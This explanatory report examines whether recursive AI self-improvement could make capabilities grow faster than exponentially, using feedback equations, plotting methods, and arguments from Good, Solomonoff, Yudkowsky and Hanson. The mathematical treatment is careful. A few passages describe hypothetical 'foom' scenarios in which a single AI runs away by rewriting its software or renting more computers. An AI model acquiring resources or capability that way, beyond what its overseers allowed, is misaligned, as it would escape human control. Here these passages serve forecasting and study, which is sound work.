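# Faster-than-exponential growth from recursive AI self-improvement

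## The claim and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems then contribute more. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have since tried to work out how fast the process could run. Some think it could make AI capabilities grow faster than exponentially.

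A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as money does at compound interest. By some measures AI already grows this way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, estimate that effective compute, which combines more and better chips with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They call this figure conservative, and at that rate effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. In faster-than-exponential growth, the yearly factor itself rises without limit, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential, however steep.

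### A technology that works on itself

Most technologies do little to raise the ability of the people who improve them. A better battery does not make its designer a better chemist, so the pace of battery research depends on the number and skill of its researchers, and it tends to slow as the easy discoveries run out. But when an AI system can write research code, run experiments or propose new training methods, improving it also provides a better researcher for the next round of research.

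The strength of a feedback loop matters a great deal. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence Explosion Kinetics*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes searching 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop has practically no effect. A loop becomes significant at what Bostrom calls "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

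Writers disagree about how broadly to define "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, fits almost anything since the dawn of humanity. Other writers reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The broad definition, which applies with or without humans in the loop, is more useful here because it leaves open how strong the feedback loop is and where it leads. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, also uses the broad definition and includes cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

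In recursive self-improvement, the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). More AI involvement in research does not by itself show that this is happening. A research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres can improve itself recursively without a single program that edits its own source code, though the process is often pictured that way. Not every improvement in an AI system is part of the loop, which is another common misunderstanding. A chatbot that learns to write better sonnets has become better at a task, but not at improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to early work by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

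### Optimisation power

Something has to be growing, and it needs a name and a unit. One candidate is optimisation power: how strongly a system can steer outcomes towards what it is searching for. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure it in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal. Count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the system reached, and divide by the total number. The result is the chance that a blind pick would have done as well. Then turn the fraction upside down and take its logarithm to base two:

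$$\text{optimisation power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one reached}}$$

Suppose an engineer has 1,024 possible designs for an antenna, and a search program picks the fourth best. Four designs, including the one picked, are at least that good. Four in 1,024 is one in 256, or one in 2^8, so the program exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. Picking the best design would have taken 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one chosen, so a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. If some outcomes are more likely than others before the search, the calculation uses probabilities instead of counts.

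The formula omits time, energy and the number of attempts, so a program that finds the antenna after ten tries scores the same as one that needs a billion. The score also depends on the options available. One reader of the post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about far more than Einstein can, without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky does not equate optimisation power with intelligence, and in the same post he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He also concedes that nobody can calculate the number of bits for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal standard, and it is more useful for defining optimisation power than for measuring it in practice.

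People who model AI progress therefore use quantities they can estimate. They write A, or A(t) for its value at time t, for the level of AI software or capability, however they choose to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls. One simple version of this measure is based on the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text. By that measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

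The shape of a growth curve can depend on the measure. Bits are logarithmic, so a system that gains one bit every year grows linearly in bits, while the outcomes it can reach become twice as rare each year, which is exponential growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo ratings measure those odds on a logarithmic scale. Both descriptions are correct, so "AI is improving faster than exponentially" has no definite meaning until the speaker names the measure. The choice matters less for a quantity that goes to infinity at a definite date, because its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date.

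In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the effort that goes into improving a system, whether from its makers or from the system itself. He divides this effort by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement, to get the rate at which intelligence rises. His optimization power is therefore an input to progress, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure a result. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, notes that Bostrom gives no units for effort, recalcitrance or intelligence. From here on, this report uses the term in Yudkowsky's sense.

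### The feedback equation

The simplest way to write down a self-improving process is to let the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

The left-hand side is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant k stands for everything that stays the same, such as the number of chips. The power p is how strongly the current level of AI affects the current speed of progress. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

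When p is below one, A keeps rising, but its growth rate (the proportional increase per year) falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is zero, the level of the technology doesn't affect the work of improving it, and A rises by the same amount each year. If p is negative, each advance slows later work, and A rises by less each year. When p is exactly one, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above one, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

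Suppose the first doubling takes a year in every case. With p at one half, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years, and a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes about 75 years. With p at one, the thousandfold gain takes ten years. With p at two, the second doubling takes six months, the third takes three, and the thousandfold gain takes just under two years. Infinitely many more doublings fit into the time left before the two-year mark, where the curve becomes vertical.

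That date is a finite-time singularity. For any power above one, and a starting level of A₀, it falls at

$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{\,1-p}}{k(p-1)}$$

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that a process which grows at least as fast as the equation must blow up no later than the equation's solution does. They want the condition to be testable against real data on power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, so that operators can certify a runaway or rule one out. Almost nobody who works with these equations expects any quantity to become infinite, because a singularity marks where a model must fail. Bostrom's book contains a growth curve that becomes infinite after 18 months, but he adds, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that the assumptions behind it would break down near the physical limits of information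 processing, "if not sooner".

The size of p depends on how research effort and recalcitrance change as the system becomes more intelligent. In Benthall's treatment of Bostrom's model, intelligence grows exponentially if research effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the system has already made the easy improvements, the two increases cancel and growth becomes approximately linear. For growth to be faster than exponential, the increase in research ability must more than offset the increase in difficulty. Economists measure this relationship with a number called the returns to research. In a later paper, Yudkowsky likewise identifies "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue.

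Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the power p is well below one when the number of researchers stays the same. Those industries have kept up steady growth only by continually increasing their research effort. To grow faster than exponentially, an AI loop would have to generate an even larger increase itself. The power can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that AI will help with some parts of its own development more than others, causing growth spurts in which p exceeds one for a while and then drops back.

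### Two meanings of "hyperexponential"

Some writers use "hyperexponential" for all growth faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this "super-exponential" growth and defines it as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Others use "hyperexponential" only when such growth has no singularity. Jafari and colleagues contrast "hyper exponential but non explosive growth", in which capability approaches infinity only as time does, with growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve for p = 2 reaches infinity at a finite date, so it is hyperexponential only in the wide sense.

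A quantity that squares itself every year is hyperexponential in both. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The yearly growth factor rises rapidly, but the quantity is finite on every date. Its base-two logarithm goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, which is ordinary exponential growth, so mathematicians call the pattern double exponential. The feedback equation above cannot produce this pattern, because every power greater than one leads to a singularity. Someone who works only with that equation therefore has no reason to distinguish the two meanings.

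This report uses "faster-than-exponential", "hyperexponential" and "superexponential" interchangeably in the wide sense, and "finite-time singularity" only for curves that reach infinity in finite time. The meanings of related terms also vary. Genewein and colleagues observe that people use "the Singularity" for any very rapid take-off of AI, including kinds with no mathematical singularity. Cunningham and colleagues restrict "intelligence explosion" to capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is stricter than most usage. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where a higher level of AI brings a higher growth rate while all outside inputs stay fixed, which corresponds to a power above one in the feedback equation. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with no additional chips.

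A single large speed-up does not make growth faster than exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, the field would make a decade of progress every year, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses could be very dangerous. But if progress was exponential before the speed-up, it would still be exponential afterward, with a constant growth rate ten times as high.

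### What the claim assumes

Nothing in the equation settles whether real AI research has a power above one. For growth in AI to be faster than exponential in fact, and for long enough to matter, the following must hold (the fifth only if the growth is to end in a singularity):

1. The work that AI systems do goes into AI research and speeds it up.
2. Gains last and compound, so that each generation of systems starts from the improved level of the one before.
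3. Each gain in research ability adds more to future progress than rising difficulty takes away, a condition that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) names "recursive criticality".
4. No slow input, such as human judgement, computing power for experiments or fresh data, holds back everything else.
5. The loop itself gets shorter: the generation time, which is the time from an AI system to the improved system it helped to build, shrinks towards zero fast enough.
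6. The measure of A tracks an ability that matters, so that a steep curve reflects more than the choice of scale.
7. A starts far enough below any ceiling for the acceleration to show before the curve flattens into an S-shape.

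## How accelerating growth looks on ordinary and logarithmic plots

Exponential growth, double exponential growth and growth towards a singularity can look alike for years. This section compares one curve of each kind, all with A starting at 1 and doubling over the first 12 months.

On the exponential curve, A keeps doubling every 12 months. On the double exponential curve, A doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. On the singular curve, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the first three take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 48 months, so A doubles infinitely many times before month 48, where the curve becomes vertical.

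| Doublings completed by | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Double exponential curve | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Singular curve | 1 | about 2.4 | about 4.8 | no limit |

The fractions in the last row arise because each doubling on the singular curve uses up a quarter of the time that remains. At month 24 half the time remains, and it takes about 2.4 cuts of a quarter to bring a quantity down to half. In general,

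$$\text{doublings by month } t = \frac{\log\left(\frac{48}{48-t}\right)}{\log\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)}$$

The double exponential curve is above the singular one from month 12 until the last month. At month 36 it stands at 128, against about 28 for the singular curve and 8 for the exponential. It is also the steepest of the three at that point, so neither height nor steepness identifies the curve with the singularity. At month 43 it is almost nine times as high as the singular curve, and at month 47 it has reached 14.1 doublings, against 13.5. The singular curve overtakes it about 24 days before the end.

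The singular curve has completed surprisingly few doublings even shortly before month 48, about 25 with a day left and about 65 with a second left. The formula puts infinitely many more in that last second.

### Ordinary and logarithmic axes

On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances represent equal amounts. If the graph is just tall enough to fit the double exponential curve at month 48, when A is 32,768, the exponential curve looks flat because it only reaches 16. The double exponential curve is at less than half a percent of the graph's height after three years, so nearly all of its rise comes in the fourth. The singular curve stays near the bottom until about month 45 and goes off the top about 20 days before the end.

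Both of the faster curves look like hockey sticks, but so does an ordinary exponential if the graph covers enough time. After 20 doublings A passes a million, and on a graph of that height the first ten doublings, which take A to 1,024, look flat. The position of the bend depends on where the graph ends, so a graph redrawn to stop after ten doublings shows a bend in the part that had looked flat.

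An ordinary axis can also make growth look like it is accelerating when its percentage rate is falling. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the dates at which the population passed each billion. It took 14 years to go from three billion to four, 13 to reach five and 12 to reach six. The intervals shrink, but each new billion is a smaller percentage increase, and the growth rate fell from about 2.1% a year in the first interval to about 1.5% in the last.

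On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so every doubling takes up the same height. The exponential curve becomes a straight line. The double exponential curve bends upwards, and its slope doubles every year. The singular curve also bends upwards, more gently for most of its length, and then turns vertical at month 48, where both the quantity and its logarithm go to infinity.

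An upward bend on a logarithmic axis means that the growth rate is rising. Johansen and Sornette found a strong upward bend in world population from year 0 to about 1970, when the growth rate peaked. A bend does not show that the growth rate will keep rising, because a one-off speed-up also bends the plot, which then runs straight again at a steeper slope.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot does not show that growth is exponential either, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line from the start of each curve to its value at month 12 passes at most 2.5% above the singular curve and about 6% above the double exponential one. One year of data from a measure of AI progress with a 10% error would not be enough to distinguish the three curves. The differences begin to show with two years of data. At month 12, a line from the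 start to month 24 passes 15% above the singular curve and 41% above the double exponential one.

How much time counts as a short stretch depends on the curve. On the singular curve, each doubling takes a quarter of the remaining time, so it has the same shape as the one before but happens faster. One doubling looks as straight in the last hour as in the first year, so an observer who always has about one doubling's worth of data would never see the curve bend.

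### Plotting against the time remaining

A third kind of plot makes the singular curve straight. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures the time left before the singularity. Each doubling multiplies A by two and multiplies the time left by three quarters, so equal steps along one axis match equal steps along the other. As an equation, the curve is

$$A(t) = \left(\frac{48}{48-t}\right)^{2.41}$$

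and the exponent, 2.41, is the steepness of the line. The exponential and double exponential curves flatten out on this plot. They reach month 48 at 16 and 32,768, while the axis stretches the final month, day and second out without end.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) drew all three plots from the same figures for the world economy's yearly output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. On ordinary axes, the figures form a hockey stick. On a logarithmic vertical axis, they still curve well away from the best straight line. Roodman then changed the horizontal axis too, placing 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 at equal intervals. The figures then fell close to a straight line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions visible only as ripples. If the line is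 extended, it reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047.

Drawing the horizontal axis requires first choosing a date for the singularity. If the chosen date is too late, a truly singular curve bends upwards on the plot, and if it is too early, the curve flattens. The right date should therefore give the straightest line, but in practice many dates do nearly as well. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population with the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and each choice captured the acceleration. When they left the date free, the fits were "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of date and exponent matched the figures almost equally well. One such fit put the singularity in 2078.

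Roodman's date of 2047 is the median estimate from a model that includes random shocks, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. When he ran the same model forward from 10,000 BCE instead of 2019, the median year of the explosion was 1527. The date therefore depends more on the level that output had reached by 2019 than on the shape of the curve before it. Dates estimated from AI data are even less certain because the data cover so few years. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a blog post about the length of tasks that AI models can complete, the date moved from November 2025 to December 2027 as the assumed exponent rose from 1 to 5. The post's author later accepted that an error had invalidated its comparison with exponential growth.

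The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, considers the log-log plot suitable for finding the exponent but "problematic" for finding the date. To find the date, he plots one divided by the population against ordinary calendar time. If the population follows a simple hyperbola, which is the feedback equation with p equal to two, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. He can therefore estimate the date from the plot without having to assume it first, as the log-log plot requires.

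However, this method gives a straight line only for that exponent. The reciprocal of A on the singular curve above does not fall in a straight line; one would have to plot A to the power of minus 0.415. One can read either the date or the exponent off such a plot only by already knowing the other, and with AI nobody knows either.

Yakovenko's plot also shows a singular trend breaking down before its predicted singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the figures lie near a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they rise above it. Yakovenko now expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030. When Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues first described the hyperbolic pattern in 1960, they put the infinity on 13 November 2026, choosing the day as a joke. Roodman points out that by 2020 the population growth rate had fallen to half its 1968 peak.

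### Rising growth rates without a singularity

A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows this with the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. In models built on the feedback equation, by contrast, a growth rate that keeps rising with A leads to a singularity.

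If the growth rate after t months is 0.1t, and growth compounds continuously, then

$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{0.05t^2}$$

This curve eventually overtakes every exponential, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero. But A is finite at every date, even after 48 months, when it is growing at a rate of 480% a month. If growth compounds only once a month, A rises more slowly, by a factor of 67 in ten months instead of 148, but it still eventually overtakes every exponential. On a logarithmic axis the curve is a parabola, which bends upwards less sharply than the double exponential, and the difference grows over time.

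These curves differ from the singular one in how quickly their doubling times shrink. When the growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, the hundredth doubling takes nearly six days. It takes about five days on the double exponential curve and roughly a hundred-thousandth of a second on the singular curve. Only the singular curve has doubling times that add up to a finite total, so only that curve reaches infinity at a finite time. A company that reported faster growth every month for a year would have good evidence of acceleration, but to infer a singularity it would need to know how the growth rate will behave at levels its systems have not reached.

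### Exponential in which unit?

Plotting A on a logarithmic axis gives the same curve as plotting the logarithm of A on an ordinary axis. Choosing an axis therefore amounts to choosing whether to measure growth in A or in its logarithm, and whether the growth is "exponential" depends on that choice.

The chess ratings mentioned earlier make this concrete. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year, and ignore draws:

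| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

This program's progress is steady when measured in Elo points, exponential when measured in odds, and levels off when measured as the chance of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that general measures of AI progress have the same problem, and that researchers seldom discuss which scale is natural, or whether any is.

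Optimisation power is also measured on a logarithmic scale. If A is the rarity of the outcome a system reaches, each doubling of A adds one bit, so the table of doublings at the start of this section is also a table of bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky took the logarithm because raw rarities soon become unwieldy. For example, it would take far more than a trillion shuffles of a book's letters to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

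Both numbers have a maximum when the set of options is fixed. For example, a search among the 1,024 antenna designs described earlier can achieve at most 10 bits of optimisation power. Optimisation power can keep following the singular curve only if there are always better and rarer outcomes to find.

The power p in the feedback equation also depends on which quantity is measured. If A grows exponentially, p is one for A but zero for the logarithm of A, which rises by the same amount each year. Milder changes of scale, such as squaring A, change p but keep it on the same side of one. The singular curve has a p of about 1.4 for A and about 1.2 for the square of A, and the singularity is at month 48 in both cases. An estimate of p is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which quantity it describes.

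### Which changes of measure keep a singularity

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a rule for when a singularity in one measure implies a singularity in another. It calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If one of two similar measures reaches infinity at some date, the other does so at the same date. A quantity and its logarithm are similar because the logarithm grows without bound as the quantity does.

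The rule separates the singular curve from the other two. The number of doublings on the singular curve becomes infinite at month 48, as A does, and so does the logarithm of that number. The logarithm of the double exponential curve grows roughly exponentially, and the logarithm of that logarithm grows roughly in a straight line. Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the unit as well as the process. A singularity remains after a switch from odds to Elo points or from rarity to bits, so researchers who disagree about those scales can still agree about whether a model has one.

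The rule does not cover a measure with an upper limit. The standard example in engineering is the average time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by 2.5 percentage points a year:

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92.5% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 95% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40 |
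| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100%. The number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola and has a singularity in year four, when the system stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. That is possible, even though the number of tasks per failure goes to infinity. If the failure rate halved each year instead, the number of tasks per failure would double each year with no singularity, because the system would approach 100% reliability without reaching it.

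Physicists call an infinity of this sort a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, and that the description also had an infinity at the centre that no change of coordinates could remove.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Hutter (2012) deliberately constructs such a singularity. He imagines a world where the only task is chess and a program's skill, I, rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same skill goes from 10 at a score of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99, and becomes infinite at perfect play. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that is probably not a real explosion of intelligence. He finds the original scale more plausible because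 a gain of 0.001 makes a player only slightly better. He allows, however, that tiny differences near the top could decide who wins a contest, and then 1/(1 − I) would describe the consequences better. The right scale depends on what the gains in skill allow a system to do.

The time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, carries the same risk. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares it to the time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Effective compute could also become infinite without general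 ability doing the same. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but perhaps not those for which nobody has a clear way to score answers during training.

Whether a curve has a singularity can also depend on how the horizontal axis measures time. Suppose AI researchers drive the singular curve, and each doubling of A lets them think a third faster. The second doubling takes nine calendar months, but the researchers are now thinking at four thirds of their original speed, so they do 12 months of thinking. Every later doubling also takes 12 months of their thinking time, so A grows at an ordinary exponential rate when plotted against that time. Hutter describes the extreme case, in which minds inside a computer experience an endless future during a finite time outside it. To those minds, the outside world would seem to slow down and finally stop.

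## The case from an optimiser that rewrites itself

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than people at every intellectual task, would also design better machines. He wrote that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". His argument contains no growth curve or equation. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the main passage.

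*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the argument relies on a repetition Good leaves implicit, in which the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Good also doesn't say how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of intelligence, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 2.

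The missing premise is that, within some class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this the "proportionality thesis". If "equal" means the same percentage, and the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, then each later machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, and intelligence grows exponentially from one generation to the next. Growth is also exponential in calendar time, unless the generations get shorter.

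### Solomonoff's artificial computer scientists

Twenty years after Good, Solomonoff (1985) put the loop into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, which he credited to a roughly constant number of human computer scientists. Once machines could do the same work, people could buy artificial computer scientists. When there were as many of these as human ones, research effort would double and the halving time would drop to two years.

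Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with the humans alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

The first equation gives the number of researchers that the money buys at the current price. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers, and A is set so that the humans alone would double x every four years. Together, the equations imply that once c is large, it increases at a rate roughly proportional to its square. This is the feedback equation with p equal to two, so c becomes infinite at a finite date.

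If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human research community has, the infinity arrives after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the growth in research capacity comes mostly from falling prices.

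Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. From then on, spending $10 million a year would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in that time, though he did not take the infinity literally. He acknowledged that his argument depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, and that for technologies not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

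The second equation assumes that a fixed number of researchers can halve the cost of computing every four years forever. If each halving instead takes twice as much research as the one before, the singularity disappears, even though the loop is still closed. With Solomonoff's $10 million a year, the community and its computing power both settle into exponential growth, doubling in a little over five years.

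### Evolution, brains and the closed loop

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improving AI in late 2008. Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a thing that improves from the process that improves it. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced ever more complicated animals, but its method, mutation and selection, hardly changed. The few changes to that method, such as sexual reproduction, sped up all later evolution. Similarly, human knowledge accumulates, and writing and science have improved the way people use their brains, but the brain itself is much the same as it was before farming.

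In Yudkowsky's reading, evolution's nearly constant method improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, while nearly constant brains improved technology exponentially or a little faster. An AI that can rewrite its own algorithms has no such fixed part, because each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. He pictures this as a graph of optimisation input against improvement output, folded back on itself so that the output becomes the input, but he gives no units for either axis.

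He concludes that an optimiser that rewrites itself should either die out or run away. He calls running away "foom", meaning that an AI becomes far more capable than anything else around within weeks or hours. A steady pace that people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thinks is unlikely.

He gave examples of self-improvement that died out. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and one can run it on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it can search for 20% more improvements in the same time. The total speed-up then rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. A more ambitious case was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules. It won a war-game championship, but its self-improvements soon stopped leading to more. Solomonoff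 had noted in 1985 that Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for itself.

There was no example of running away, so that half of the argument rested on theory.

### The toy equations

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, begins with a bond. A man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year has raised his income once, and his total earnings still rise in a straight line, y = At. If he reinvests the payments, his earnings depend on what he has already accumulated:

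$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = e^{At}$$

Reinvestment has turned a straight line into an exponential (he leaves out the constants of integration).

He then does the same to Moore's law, which he takes as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months. With human engineers, speed s grows exponentially with time, or s = e^t in suitable units. Now suppose the engineers are software running on the chips they design, along with the rest of the economy. Let y be the amount of thinking time they have had. They accumulate it at the speed of their computers, and that speed depends on how much thinking they have already done:

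$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y \quad\Rightarrow\quad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

The speed is 1/(C − t), so it becomes infinite at time C, as does the thinking time. Speed therefore grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in Solomonoff's equations. Yudkowsky also gives a version in whole doublings, which take 18 months, then nine, then four and a half, and so on, for a total of 36 months. In the equation, speed becomes infinite sooner, after about 26 months, because the engineers benefit from each small gain at once instead of waiting for the speed to double.

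The argument depends on measuring progress against thinking time. We can't tell from the historical record whether that is right, because human brains have always run at the same speed, so Moore's law fits calendar time and the engineers' thinking time equally well. When Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about this in 2001, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them, which would keep Moore's law on its old schedule. Yudkowsky asks why the two rates should match. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it hard to believe that it would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

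The 2008 post also tests the strength of a feedback loop by adding to the accumulated stock from outside and seeing how much the growth rate changes. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's human engineers had computers from ten years in the future, a doubling might take 17 months instead of 18. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would buy more of the old machines. If the engineers were themselves software, chips six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast. For minds running 256 times as fast as people, a standstill in chip design lasting ten subjective years would take two weeks of calendar time.

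Yudkowsky says the scenario is not "the tiniest bit realistic". It also makes minds faster without improving their design, which he expects to matter more than speed.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had named the quantity that decides the matter "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what an AI gains when it uses its thinking to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. He introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, but warns that he is not arguing by analogy.

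The chain reaction in Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below one. If k had reached 1.0006 from the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

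Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI with this number:

- With k below one, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose that an amount of work w buys an improvement of only log(w), as it might where good solutions are exponentially rare. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base two, the first round yields 9.97 units. Reinvesting them raises the yield to 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who objects that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people.
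- With a prompt k well above one, a single AI runs away by rewriting its software or renting more computers, without having to wait for new chip factories.

How long a gain takes matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky notes that an investment that multiplies money by 100 in a year is far worse than one that multiplies it by 1.001 in an hour. Reinvested hourly, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI that could do either would therefore improve its code, which takes less time, before building factories.

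The reaction in a pile with a constant k above one grows exponentially, however large k is. Growth is faster than exponential only if k keeps rising or the cycle keeps getting shorter. An AI could therefore be "supercritical" in Yudkowsky's sense, and improve alarmingly fast, while its ability grew only exponentially, for example by doubling every day.

### What brains and chess show

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If each step in intelligence were much harder than the last, later steps should have taken much longer, but the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Reaching human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size either, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains.

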